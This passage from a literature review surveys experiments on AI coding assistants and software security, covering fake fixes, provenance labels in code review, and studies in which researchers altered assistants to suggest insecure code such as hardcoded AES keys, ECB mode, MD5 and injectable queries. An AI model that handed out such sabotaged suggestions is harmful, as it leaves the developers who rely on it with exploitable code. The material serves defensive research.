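Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on whether people recognized that their code was insecure. This does not show that Copilot had no effect, because the experiment may have had too few people to detect one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, writes that researchers often incorrectly conclude that there is no effect when a result is not significant.

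On the OAuth task, five of the 22 people without Copilot recognized that their solution was insecure, compared with two of the 22 with it. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of Copilot to 35 points against it. The data are therefore compatible both with no effect and with Copilot leaving many more developers unaware that their code is insecure.

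To show that an effect is negligible, researchers have to decide how large an effect would matter and then test whether the data exclude it. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026) recommends such equivalence tests. Sandoval and colleagues used a one-sided version, a non-inferiority test, which supports the claim that any harm is smaller than a chosen limit. The other experiments can't support that claim, even the larger one in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* by Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), which tested 159 developers and found no significant difference in security between those with and without Google's Gemini.

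If every program in both groups is insecure, the share of secure programs cannot show whether the assistant made the code worse. Counting individual misuses helps only a little, because most of them occurred in nearly all of the programs or in hardly any.

### Fake fixes

Repairing a vulnerability creates another chance for misplaced confidence, because a programmer can stop one attack and think the problem is solved. Take the database query that inserted whatever the user typed into an SQL command. Suppose a programmer adds two lines to it:

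```python
if "' OR '1'='1" in major:
    raise ValueError("invalid major")
mycursor.execute("SELECT * FROM STUDENTS WHERE MAJOR='" + major + "'")
```

The program now rejects the original attack and still finds the physics students. But `' OR '2'='2` gets through and returns everybody's records.

In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) define a fake fix as a patch that passes the tests the programmer can see but leaves the cause of the vulnerability in place. They plan to test whether AI help makes fake fixes more common. Participants will repair vulnerable Python programs without being told the flaw's location or type. They can run the visible tests, which include one known attack, as often as they like. When they submit their final version, hidden "Ghost Tests" will run other attacks on the same program. The researchers checked that known correct patches pass these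 hidden tests and that the original vulnerable code fails them.

In the planned analysis, a patch counts as fake if it passes the functional tests but fails any security test, including a visible one. This is slightly broader than the definition given in words, because it would include a patch from a programmer who gave up and submitted it knowing that a visible security test still failed.

Biolo and colleagues plan to recruit 60 freelance developers. After two training tasks, each developer will repair two programs with an AI model and two without, with up to 30 minutes per program. The researchers expect the model to make developers faster but to increase the share of fake fixes. Participants will choose from a list of small, free models, so the results may not carry over to stronger coding agents.

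So far, Biolo and colleagues have reported only a pilot with eight PhD students, run to test the setup. Each condition had 16 submissions and a limit of 20 minutes, and the only model was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. There were two fake fixes without the model and none with it. This is the opposite of what the researchers expect, but the numbers are far too small to establish the direction of the effect. The pilot also revealed practical problems. Many sessions reached the time limit, and one participant used a different AI model from the one provided. Some participants noticed that changing a single line could make the visible tests pass, which left them unsure whether their patch was correct.

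The same problem affects fully automated repair. *P2Patch* (2026) presents a system that searches for a new working attack after each patch, instead of only checking that the first one no longer works.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Tasks | Model | Security measure | Result with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | codex-davinci-002 | Grade for each answer | Fewer secure answers on four tasks |
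| Sandoval and colleagues | Linked list in C | code-cushman-001 | Severe flaws per line | Slightly fewer flaws per line |
| Asare and colleagues | Two functions in C | Copilot, based on Codex | Share of listed vulnerabilities avoided | No significant difference |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Two security APIs in Java | Copilot with GPT-4o | Each kind of misuse | No significant difference |

*How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) argues that findings about AI-generated code often conflict because researchers evaluate it inconsistently. The linked-list experiment illustrates this, because the assistant group did better per line, slightly worse per function and much worse in total.

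Decisions about which programs to grade can also affect the result. Mousavi and colleagues did not analyze the security of OAuth programs that were too far from working, and more people without Copilot failed to finish. If the people who failed were also the weakest at security, leaving them out makes the group without Copilot look better. Egli and Balebako recommend grading only working code, which avoids judging the security of a program that doesn't run, but a comparison between groups then needs to note this possible bias.

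The choice of model explains less of the difference in results. Perry et al. and Sandoval et al. used OpenAI models from the same family and period but got different results. Mousavi et al. used a newer model and still found no fully secure program. The effect of the programming language is also hard to isolate, because the tasks changed along with it.

The task probably matters more. An assistant makes code less secure if people accept suggestions that are less secure than what they would have written themselves. In the Stanford encryption task, few people in the control group submitted insecure code, so a weak cipher from the assistant could make the code much less secure. In the linked-list experiment, five programs written entirely by the model had about two severe flaws per function, similar to those of students working alone, so accepting its suggestions changed little. In the JSSE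 task, people forgot to check the server's name with or without help. This explanation fits the results, but none of these four experiments deliberately varied the gap between what the assistant suggested and what people could write alone.

Chance may also explain some of the disagreement. The Stanford result was statistically weak, and the studies by Asare and colleagues and by Mousavi and colleagues had small samples, so they could easily have missed an effect of similar size.

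## Experiments with assistants altered to suggest insecure code

By altering an assistant, researchers can choose the flaw and show it to everyone who asks for help. A flaw left in the finished program is then better evidence that the developer failed to notice it than it would be with an ordinary assistant. In the three experiments below, many developers missed or kept the flawed code, including some who worked in security and some who had received a warning.

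### What programmers trust

Oh and colleagues began with an online survey of 238 people. Nine in ten were students, though most had been paid for programming at some point, and 95% had used an AI coding tool. The survey distinguished completion tools, which suggest the next piece of code as the programmer types, from tools that write a whole snippet from an English description. About half of the respondents said they often or always trusted completions, but only 12% said the same of whole snippets. The greater trust in completions is not surprising, because most users of completion tools used IntelliSense, a feature of Microsoft's code editor that mainly fills in function and parameter names.

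Trust depended mostly on whether the code worked. Only three people gave security as a reason for distrusting the tools.

The survey also included a small detection test, which asked respondents to point out the vulnerable lines in two snippets. One had a key-management vulnerability, which 41% of respondents found, and the other had an encryption vulnerability, which 18% found. Only 8% found both, although 69% had taken a security course. People who reported security experience trusted AI-generated code more than others did. Oh and colleagues think these people were more confident that they could spot and fix problems, but reported experience had only a weak positive correlation with test scores (0.18).

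### Thirty developers and four flaws

For the laboratory study, Oh and colleagues recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years of programming experience. Ten used a completion tool, ten used a chat-style tool that wrote snippets on request, and ten worked without an AI tool. Each group included four people who worked in cybersecurity. Both tools ran inside the editor that most participants normally used. They were based on CodeGen, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, rather than ChatGPT, which the paper's title mentions. The researchers didn't tell participants that the tools were altered or that the study was about security.

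Each developer did three tasks in Python: encrypting social security numbers, writing the student database query, and finding the internet address of a website by running a system command. For the encryption task, the altered tools suggested code with two flaws:

```python
key = b"7bd378093dce12fe"
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)
```

The key looks random, but it is the same every time, and anyone who can read the program can read the key. The second line selects ECB, a mode that encrypts each 16-byte block separately and always turns the same block into the same output. A social security number fits into one block, so an attacker who has stolen the database and can get the program to encrypt chosen numbers can look for matches without knowing the key. A developer who tests the program will see text that looks scrambled and decrypts correctly.

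For the system command, the tools suggested passing the website's name through the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A user could then add a second command after the name, and the computer would run it.

The table shows how many developers handed in each flaw and, in brackets, how many of them had taken it from the altered tool.

| Flaw | Chat-style tool | Completion tool | No AI tool |
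|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

With ten people and four flaws, each group with a tool had 40 chances to take insecure code from it. The chat users did so 33 times and the completion users 13 times. Oh and colleagues report a chi-squared test with a p-value below 0.0005 for this difference. That p-value is too small, because their test treated all 80 outcomes as independent although each person contributed four. But the difference is still significant when each person is counted once. Seven of the ten chat users took all four insecure suggestions and none of the completion users did, which gives a p-value of about 0.003 in Fisher's exact test.

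The results also support the idea that an assistant does harm where its suggestions are worse than what developers would have written without it. The chat-style tool suggested insecure code on every task. This made no visible difference on the database task, because nine of the ten developers without a tool also wrote an injectable query. But use of the weak encryption mode rose from one in nine developers without a tool to eight in ten with the chat-style tool. Developers without a tool also copied code, and four of them started from the same web page, whose example happened to use a random key and a safe mode.

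No group used an unaltered assistant, so the experiment can't separate the harm caused by the alteration from any harm that would have occurred without it.

### Checking a snippet and checking a completion

The chat users took much more of the insecure code partly because the two groups worked in a different order. A completion tool can suggest little in an empty file, so most people in that group first looked for an example on the web. They then had a working example to compare with the tool's suggestions. The chat users could get a whole program right away. They typed a short request such as "Generate AES encryption", skimmed the reply for its logic and ran it. They submitted the code if the output was what they expected, though four of them weren't confident that they understood it.

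One chat user (G6 in the paper) noticed this effect on herself. After the database task, she decided not to open the tool for the system command task, because otherwise "I'd end up thinking its suggested code was the only way to go". The code she wrote for that task was safe.

Much of the difference between the groups reflects how often participants considered the flawed suggestion, so it does not show that the completion users checked more carefully. Five completion users pasted code from web pages, which kept the tool from making its suggestion. Three others typed code while looking at a web page and often ignored the tool because they already knew what they wanted to write. The experiment was meant to expose every participant to the flaw, and it did so more reliably with the chat-style tool.

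Completion users were also vulnerable when they got stuck. C8, who worked in cybersecurity, had chosen a safe encryption mode when the program produced an unrelated error. While C8 was trying to fix the error, the tool suggested ECB, a flawed mode, and C8 accepted it to get the program running. An error about the key's length led C8 to accept the fixed key too.

### Rejected suggestions

A participant's decision to accept or reject insecure code doesn't prove whether they noticed the flaw. The chat users avoided the tool's insecure code in seven of 40 cases. One was G6's system command, for which she never used the tool. Three belonged to G10, who avoided the tool's code on two tasks because he wasn't sure it was reliable, and then wrote a fixed key of his own. He might have rejected secure code for the same reason, but the tool's suggestions at these points were always insecure, so a false-alarm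 rate can't be calculated.

In the remaining three cases, the developer changed something specific. G6 replaced the weak encryption mode. G7, the developer who had tried to generate a random key before going back to the fixed one, rewrote the database query safely and added a filter to the system command:

```python
if domain.find('|') != -1 or domain.find(';') != -1 or domain.find('&') != -1:
    return ""
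```

This filter rejects names containing any of three characters that can join one command to another. Oh and colleagues count the result as secure, but G7's program still passes the name through the shell, which also runs any command written inside `$(...)`, and the filter doesn't block that syntax. G7 saw the danger but didn't remove it. This is close to what Biolo and colleagues call a fake fix. If Oh and colleagues had graded it as one, eight of the ten chat users would have failed the task.

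Working in security did little to help participants avoid insecure suggestions. Among those with an AI tool, the eight security specialists accepted 20 of 32 insecure suggestions and the twelve other developers accepted 26 of 48. In interviews afterwards, most specialists knew about problems such as SQL injection, but many were unfamiliar with good practice in cryptography. They said they had concentrated on getting the programs to work in the time available. The specialists' knowledge varied a lot, so Oh and colleagues advise caution here.

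In all three groups, developers were most confident that they understood their code on the database task, since many of them use SQL at work. Yet this familiarity didn't protect them from one of SQL's best-known vulnerabilities, and nearly all their queries were open to injection. The ratings don't establish overconfidence, because developers were rating how well they understood the code, not how secure it was.

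### Warnings about insecure advice

In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior in a Manipulated ChatGPT Study*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) tested whether giving developers a reason to be careful makes a difference. They had 76 freelance developers write code for storing passwords. In three of the four conditions, participants had an assistant that resembled ChatGPT and recommended MD5.

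A well-designed program doesn't store a password itself. It stores a hash, a value computed from the password that nobody can directly turn back into it. When the user logs in, the program hashes the typed password again and checks whether the two values match. MD5 is a hash function from the early 1990s. In Python, the first of these lines uses it, and the second uses a modern alternative called Argon2:

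```python
stored = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
stored = PasswordHasher().hash(password)
```

Both produce an unreadable string, and login works with either. But MD5 is so fast that an attacker with a stolen database can try billions of guesses per second on ordinary graphics cards. The first line also gives users with the same password the same hash, which lets an attacker look up common passwords in a table prepared in advance. Argon2 is deliberately slow and needs a lot of memory, and the second line adds a different random value, called a salt, to each password.

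Naiakshina and colleagues tried three interventions: security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and password storage guidelines from OWASP and the US standards institute NIST. All three made participants more aware of security. But 32% of those warned about insecure AI suggestions still accepted a weak one, wrongly thinking it was secure. Many of them said they were confident in their choice.

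This is stronger evidence of failed detection than an insecure program alone, because the researchers know that these participants had a reason to check the advice and believed it was sound. MD5 may be especially likely to pass a superficial check, because someone who remembers that passwords should be hashed will see that the suggested code hashes them. After a general warning, that person may be suspicious but still not know that some hash functions are unfit for passwords.

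Biolo and colleagues summarize the experiment as showing that neither warnings nor prompts overcame developers' over-reliance on the assistant. That is fair if "overcame" means "eliminated", but the interventions did have some effect, since they raised awareness. The 32% figure doesn't show how effective the warnings were, because that depends on how many people would have accepted the same advice without a warning.

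### Participants who noticed nothing

In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) report how many participants noticed the flaws, which is a more direct measure of detection than the number of flaws in the final code. The 21 participants had experience in programming and cybersecurity. Each used ChatGPT in one of two setups that the researchers had altered to produce vulnerable code. Seven of eight participants missed the vulnerabilities in one setup, and 10 of 13 missed them in the other.

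Across the two setups, 17 of 21 people (81%) missed the flaws. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 95%, so the experiment supports the claim that most such participants miss flaws of this kind but gives only a rough estimate of the rate. The setups had far too few participants to compare their results.

After seeing what had happened, 13 of the 21 said they had "rarely" or "never" considered that somebody might tamper with an assistant in this way. That could explain why they weren't looking for sabotage, but developers can find a vulnerability without suspecting sabotage, and the same code would be dangerous even if the assistant had produced it by mistake.

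### Would people behave this way at work?

Participants may trust a tool because researchers gave it to them. They have no history with it, they probably assume that somebody has tested it, and they face no consequences if the code is insecure. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were unrelated to the developers' real work, and that people may have paid less attention to security as a result. The researchers asked participants to act as if they were responsible for the application, and built the tools into a familiar editor. This made the situation more realistic, but participants could still trust the tools because researchers had provided them.

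Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, avoided the problem by letting participants choose their own, unaltered assistants. They gave a password storage task to 21 students and then to 80 freelance developers. In the student study, all but three participants used an AI assistant, and copying its code was common even though many were sceptical of its security advice. This shows that people copy code without much checking even when researchers don't supply the assistant. But because nobody controlled what the assistants suggested, the experiment has no acceptance rate to compare with the 33 of 40 among the chat users.

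A bigger problem is that participants may ignore security because nobody asked for it. Researchers knew this before AI assistants became common. In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018), only two of 20 participants who had not been primed to think about security tried to store passwords safely. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, gave a password task to freelancers who knew they were taking part in a study. Five of 21 submitted secure code when they weren't asked for security, compared with 15 of 22 when they were.

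Yardim and colleagues found that asking developers to store a password securely still works. Among their 80 freelancers, this instruction significantly improved the results, and people told both to store the password securely and to use AI scored higher than those who did not use AI. One of the students, who had no security instruction, adopted every part of a ChatGPT reply except its mention of a secure way to hash the password, and later said they would have stored it securely in a company. A participant like this would look much the same in the data as one who couldn't recognize insecure code.

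The objection is strong for the database query and system command tasks in the study by Oh and colleagues, where the instructions described only what the program should do. It is weaker for the encryption task, where the scenario called for storing social security numbers securely and all ten chat users still submitted a fixed key. It also can't explain why some people accepted MD5 after being notified about insecure recommendations.

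The flaws that researchers choose may differ from the mistakes an ordinary model makes. Oh and colleagues based theirs on errors that earlier research had found common among developers, and most of their control group made the SQL mistake without any tool. Unaltered assistants have given similar advice. In 2023, a student in the experiment by Yardim and colleagues told ChatGPT that they could not add libraries and asked how to hash a password. The reply used SHA-256, another fast hash function, without a salt.

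But ChatGPT had first recommended bcrypt, a slow hash function designed for passwords, and offered the weaker code only after the student had trouble installing it. Someone using an ordinary assistant may see good advice as well as bad, or get a better answer by asking again. An altered assistant is more likely to repeat the flaw, so it tests developers more harshly than everyday use does.

The age of the models could also have the opposite effect. CodeGen was weak by today's standards, and G10 avoided its code because he doubted it worked. If he had known such tools were reliable, he said, "I'd be totally okay with using the suggested code". Current assistants produce working code much more often, so developers who judge a tool by whether its code runs have less reason to be careful with it. Yardim and colleagues expect findings from older models to remain useful because, they argue, developers'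 habits change more slowly than the tools do.

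## Whether knowing that code came from an AI changes the review

Someone who asks an assistant for code knows that an AI wrote it, but a reviewer who opens a colleague's pull request may not. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) report in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* that code-review tools increasingly show provenance labels, which indicate whether a person or an AI wrote the code. These labels could help reviewers find flaws or just make them more suspicious.

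Researchers test this by showing people the same code with different information about who wrote it. In two recent experiments, people who believed that an AI had written the code looked at it for longer, and in one they also repaired more bugs. In a third, much larger experiment, the label made no difference to how people rated the code. None of the three measured whether reviewers detected more of the code's flaws.

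### What eye tracking records

Several of these experiments used an eye tracker, which records where on the screen a person is looking. Researchers divide the recording into fixations and saccades. During a fixation, the eye rests on one spot long enough to take in what is there, usually at least 200 milliseconds. A saccade is the quick jump from one fixation to the next. Adding up the fixation time on a particular function, for example, shows how long someone spent looking at it. People who read closely tend to make shorter saccades than people who skim, so some researchers use saccade length to measure thoroughness.

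Neither measure shows what the person understood. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) note in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* that a long fixation time can mean either interest or difficulty. In *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort, Trustworthiness Perceptions*, programmers fixated more often and for longer on code that researchers had altered, for instance by making it less readable. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes a comparison of 207 people in which novices looked at code for longer than experts did, so a person who looks at a line for longer may simply be confused by it.

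*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people who spent longer on buggy code also found more bugs. But a label saying who wrote the code can change where people look without changing their verdicts. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), ten students reviewed six bug fixes for a charting program. For each student, the researchers randomly attributed three fixes to a person and three to an automated repair tool.

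The students looked more at the code when a fix was labelled as a person's and more at the tests when it was labelled as the tool's. They took about 350 seconds per fix in both cases, and judged 60% of fixes correctly under the human label and 65% under the machine label. With only ten students, the experiment could have been too small to detect a sizeable difference in accuracy.

### Less attention to code written with Copilot

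*How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022) compared working with GitHub Copilot to working with another person. Twenty-one students wrote a text version of Minesweeper in Python. Each spent 20 minutes with Copilot and 20 minutes with a human partner, typing for half of that time with the partner and watching for the other half. The eye-tracking data from 15 students were usable.

Al Madi measured how long students looked at each token, a single element of code such as a name. They averaged 585 milliseconds with Copilot, 696 when they typed while working with a human partner, and 664 when the partner typed. Students also made fewer fixations per token with Copilot. Al Madi suggests that the reason may be automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine without checking it, and reports that some participants accepted suggestions with little or no inspection.

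The result could also arise because students had less time for each line with Copilot. After adjusting for session length, they produced an average of 19 lines with it, compared with 11 and 15 in the two human conditions. A partner who talks about the code also gives people a reason to look at it again. The p-values below 0.001 come from a one-way analysis of variance, which does not account for the same 15 people supplying all the measurements.

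The students always knew when they were using Copilot, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing that an AI wrote the code from the effect of working with the tool. Al Madi did not count the bugs the students caught.

### Telling programmers that Copilot wrote the code

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, varied only what they told people about the code's origin. They used prompts that led Copilot to make typical mistakes as it wrote parts of three Java programs: a search for a path through a grid of numbers, a calculator and a zoo management system. They then gave the same code, with the same 12 bugs, to 28 people, mostly students. The researchers told 14 of them, chosen at random, that Copilot had written the code. They told the other 14 nothing about its origin, and 11 of these said afterwards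 that they hadn't realized an AI had written it.

Some of Copilot's mistakes were odd. In the zoo program, it gave a lion feathers instead of setting its fur colour. In the path program, it wrote the answers to the sample problems directly into the code instead of calculating them. Participants had 20 minutes per program to check and repair the code. They could run it, use a debugger and ask Copilot for help, but they couldn't search the web.

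The informed group repaired 58% of the bugs on average, and the uninformed group 45% (p = 0.042). That is about seven of the 12 bugs compared with a little over five. The informed group did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. It also worked harder:

| Average per program | Informed | Not informed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported effort (NASA Task Load Index) | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |
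| Total fixation time | 254 s | 207 s | 0.050 |
| Time spent reading the instructions | 49 s | 67 s | 0.029 |
| Uses of search and code-tracing features | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |

Tang and colleagues call results with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 "partially significant". They compared many measures, and some would probably fall below 0.10 by chance, so the evidence that informed people searched more is weak. The evidence for a difference in repairs is stronger, but with a p-value of 0.042 and 14 people per group, it needs replication.

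They also conclude that informed participants paid more attention to the comments that had served as Copilot's prompts. But they report a higher ratio of time on code to time on comments in the informed group (0.23 compared with 0.18), which would mean the opposite. They may have inverted the ratio, because 0.23 would otherwise mean that people spent about four times as long on the comments as on the code.

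The higher repair rate suggests that the disclosure helped participants detect bugs. But the informed group also used Copilot almost twice as often, and some of its extra repairs may have come from Copilot's suggestions. Every function that participants had to check contained a bug, so the experiment could not measure how often they would flag correct functions as buggy.

The disclosure may have helped because it was true and told people what kind of mistakes to expect. The hard-coded answers in the path program confused several participants, and one thought at first that the numbers had a special meaning. Someone who knows that Copilot wrote the code may spend less time looking for a hidden reason. Another participant expected Copilot to get repetitive code right and logic wrong, and said they would concentrate on the logic.

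Knowledge of an AI tool's typical mistakes becomes outdated as the tool changes. The sample recordings in the paper date from autumn 2022, so participants were looking for the mistakes of an early version of Copilot. A programmer who expects errors that look obviously out of place may be less prepared for a current model's mistakes, which are probably subtler.

### Human-written code with a false AI label

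Khojah and colleagues put AI labels on code that people had written, to isolate the effect of believing that an AI wrote it. They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organizations, who averaged seven years in the industry. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, with up to ten minutes for each. The code came from versions of two open-source projects that predate the release of GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT.

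The researchers seeded the files with faults, such as a wrong variable or function call, and with signs of poor design, such as a badly named function. They also selected seven passages to label. Each participant saw four files. In two of them, the selected passages were highlighted, and a comment above each named a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, as the author and gave the prompt and time of generation. Each selected passage was labeled for half of the participants.

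Participants didn't know beforehand that the study involved AI-generated code. Before the reviews, the researchers asked them to imagine working for a company that let programmers use CodeForgeAI if they labelled its output.

Khojah and colleagues did not score whether participants detected the seeded faults, so the experiment has no detection rate, with or without the label. They added the faults to make the reviews realistic and told participants that they would not assess their performance. Participants wrote comments and decided whether to approve each pull request, but the paper analyses only their eye movements and interviews.

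It does show that people looked at labelled code for longer. On a six-line passage with nested conditions, the label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15, an increase of a third. On a more complex 25-line passage, it added 15 seconds, or 60%. That was the largest effect and isn't typical, since the label made almost no difference for short, simple passages.

The researchers estimated the label's effect with a statistical model on a logarithmic scale. The coefficient was 0.33, with a 95% credible interval from 0.09 to 0.56, meaning that, given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. Since e^0.33 is about 1.39, the estimate corresponds to looking about 39% longer, before the model adjusts for the particular passage.

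Saccades were about as long with the label as without it. They measured roughly 85 to 110 pixels, and the label changed their length by two or three pixels for most passages. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly.

That conclusion assumes that saccade length measures thoroughness. If someone reads a passage twice in the same way, the fixation time doubles but the saccades stay the same length, and most people would call two readings more thorough than one. The researchers could have tested whether the extra time was useful by counting the faults participants found.

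It is also unclear what made people look longer, because the labelled passages had highlighting and a prompt as well as the claim that an AI wrote them, and the unlabelled passages had none of these. Of the 14 participants who said in interviews that they had used the prompt, five treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth to check that the code matched it, seven used it as documentation to understand the code, and two did both. To isolate the effect of the claimed AI origin, the researchers could have given the other passages a similar header with a human author and a description of the task.

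Twenty participants, including a software engineer who soon decided that "it's all code", said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The other 12 adjusted their criteria according to what they expected from an AI. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors and looked for problems with style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. If people act on these expectations, a label could make a trusting reviewer more likely to miss a logical flaw.

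But participants did not always describe their own reviews accurately. A test manager who trusted AI code more than human code reported paying little attention to the labelled passages, yet spent longer on the files that contained them. Many participants said they reviewed labelled code more thoroughly, but their saccades were no shorter. This is a reason to be careful with surveys of trust in AI-written pull requests, such as the one in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026).

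### AI disclosure and seniority at Microsoft

Butler and colleagues tested whether labeling code as AI-assisted changes people's opinion of the code and its author. In October and November 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four snippets. Each snippet came with its author's name and job title, either Level 1 Engineer or Principal Engineer. The commit message, a short description of the change, ended by stating either that AI had assisted with the code or that no AI had been used. The researchers randomly assigned the titles and AI statements to the snippets.

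After each review, participants rated the code's quality, readability and security, as well as the author's competence and laziness. They also said whether they would recommend the author for a job. The researchers counted each participant's comments on the code.

The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes. The estimated effect on ratings of the author's competence was a drop of 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.13 to a gain of 0.06, which rules out a large penalty. Butler and colleagues had reason to expect a penalty of about 0.28, based on an experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company. In that experiment, reviewers who had not adopted AI rated authors who used it as less competent, while reviewers who had adopted it showed almost no bias.

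The author's job title did affect the ratings. Although the code was the same, participants rated junior authors 0.18 standard deviations lower on competence and their code 0.15 lower, and they rated the code as less secure. In *Exploring Social Signals in Code Review*, an eye-tracking experiment with students, Butler and colleagues found that the author's seniority affected how long people spent on a pull request but not how they rated its quality.

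Of the four snippets, two contained two seeded bugs each, one contained four, and one contained none. Butler and colleagues do not report how many of these bugs participants found. They counted comments without grading them, so a comment that identified a bug counted the same as one that suggested a better variable name. After some participants left no comments even on snippets with bugs, the researchers began requiring at least one comment per review. Similar security ratings don't imply similar detection either, because an engineer could find a flaw in one snippet, miss it in another, and still rate both equally secure.

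Some participants may have missed the AI disclosure, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. Butler and colleagues did not check whether each participant noticed it, but 28 of 238 written responses about snippets with the disclosure mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 about snippets without it, so at least some participants did.

An older experiment by Huang and colleagues is weak evidence of a bias against machine-written code, though it is sometimes cited as showing one. Students in a brain scanner had 25 seconds to judge each of 60 pull requests, which were attributed to men, women or an automated repair tool. They accepted 78.0% of the pull requests attributed to the tool, 79.7% of those attributed to men and 84.4% of those attributed to women. The paper reports a significant difference across the three groups, but this mostly reflects the higher rate for women. The gap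 of less than two percentage points between the tool and men could easily be chance.

### Why a label matters in some experiments and not in others

| Experiment | Participants | Label | Task | Effect of the AI or machine label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 37 students | Random | Review | Slightly lower acceptance than for men |
| Bertram and colleagues | 10 students | Random | Review | More attention to tests, no clear change in accuracy |
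| Tang and colleagues | 28, mostly students | True | Repair | More repairs and more effort |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | False | Review | Longer fixation time, detection not scored |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 engineers | Random | Review | No clear change in ratings or comments, detection not scored |

The experiments measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The Microsoft engineers could have looked longer at code with an AI disclosure and still given it the same ratings. Something similar happened in Bertram and colleagues' study, where the label changed what students looked at but had no clear effect on their decisions.

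The effect of a label also depends on whether it is true. Tang and colleagues told people correctly where the code came from, and some of its mistakes were unusual for a human programmer, so knowing the source could help people find them. A reviewer who is falsely told that code came from an AI can end up looking for the wrong kinds of mistakes. Experiments with false labels can isolate the effect of belief, but they can't show how much accurate information helps. The experiment by Tang and colleagues is closer to real use in this respect, because most real labels are presumably true.

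The task also differed. Programmers who repair code can run it, see what goes wrong and try again, so extra effort has a good chance of producing a fix. The reviewers in the experiment by Khojah and colleagues had no tests and could only read the code. Reading for another 15 seconds might reveal a flaw, but a reviewer who has misunderstood the code gets no feedback from doing so.

People's experience with AI may explain some of the remaining difference. Twenty of the 28 participants in the repair experiment had never used Copilot, so learning that it had written the code may have made them more careful. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to generate code. Butler and colleagues think this is why they found no penalty, and the pattern Gai and colleagues reported fits that explanation. But neither team assigned people to use AI, so those who used it may already have had different attitudes.

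If this explanation is right, labels will affect reviewers less as AI-written code becomes normal. They will also be less useful for deciding what to check once nearly every pull request has one.

None of these five experiments reports a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for both labelled and unlabelled code, so they can't show whether labels are a good safeguard. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* comes closer because it measured both misses and false alarms.

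## When developers accept incorrect code suggestions

Code can be free of vulnerabilities and still do the wrong thing, and a developer has to understand the code to notice. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, cite user studies in which early users of GitHub Copilot often struggled to understand its code, and some avoided using it for that reason. They also cite a survey of 410 developers, 16% of whom called not understanding the generated code an important reason for not using such tools.

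Developers who set aside code they don't understand avoid its mistakes, but others accept it anyway. When Li and colleagues piloted their experiment with five professional developers, many copied the AI's solution without fully understanding the problem it was supposed to solve. The researchers then changed the procedure so that everyone had to attempt the problem alone first.

### The same mistake in simple and complex code

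The most direct evidence on wrong suggestions comes from *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, an experiment on code revisions by Singh, Sovrano, Hellendoorn and Bacchelli. A code revision is a change that someone proposes to a specific piece of code under review, in response to a reviewer's comment. Platforms such as GitHub show it next to the code, and others can accept or reject it with a single action.

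Here is an invented example. A library's program decides whether a book is late, using the number of days since the borrower took it out. A book is late from the day after its due date. A reviewer comments that the loan period has changed from 21 days to 14, and someone proposes this revision, in which a minus sign marks the old line and a plus sign the new one:

```diff
 def is_late(days_out):
-    return days_out > 21
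+    return days_out >= 14
```

The new number is right, but `>` has become `>=`, so the program marks a book late on day 14, when it is only due. To find this off-by-one error, a reader has to check day 14, because the program gives the right answer for days such as 10 and 20.

Now suppose that the reviewer also wants each renewal to add another 14 days, and wants the program to ignore days when the library is closed. The revision might look like this:

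```diff
 def late_loans(loans, today, closed):
     late = []
     for loan in loans:
         end = loan.returned or today
         days_out = (end - loan.borrowed).days
-        if days_out > 21:
+        days_out -= sum(loan.borrowed < day <= end for day in closed)
+        if days_out >= 14 * (1 + loan.renewals):
             late.append(loan)
     return late
```

The mistake is the same, but a reader now has to work out several other things before checking the due date:

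- `end` is the day the borrower returned the book, or today if they still have it.
- The subtraction leaves out the day of borrowing, so a book that someone took out yesterday has been out for one day.
- The first new line removes closed days, and it also leaves out the day of borrowing, so the two counts match.
- A book with one renewal is due after 28 days.

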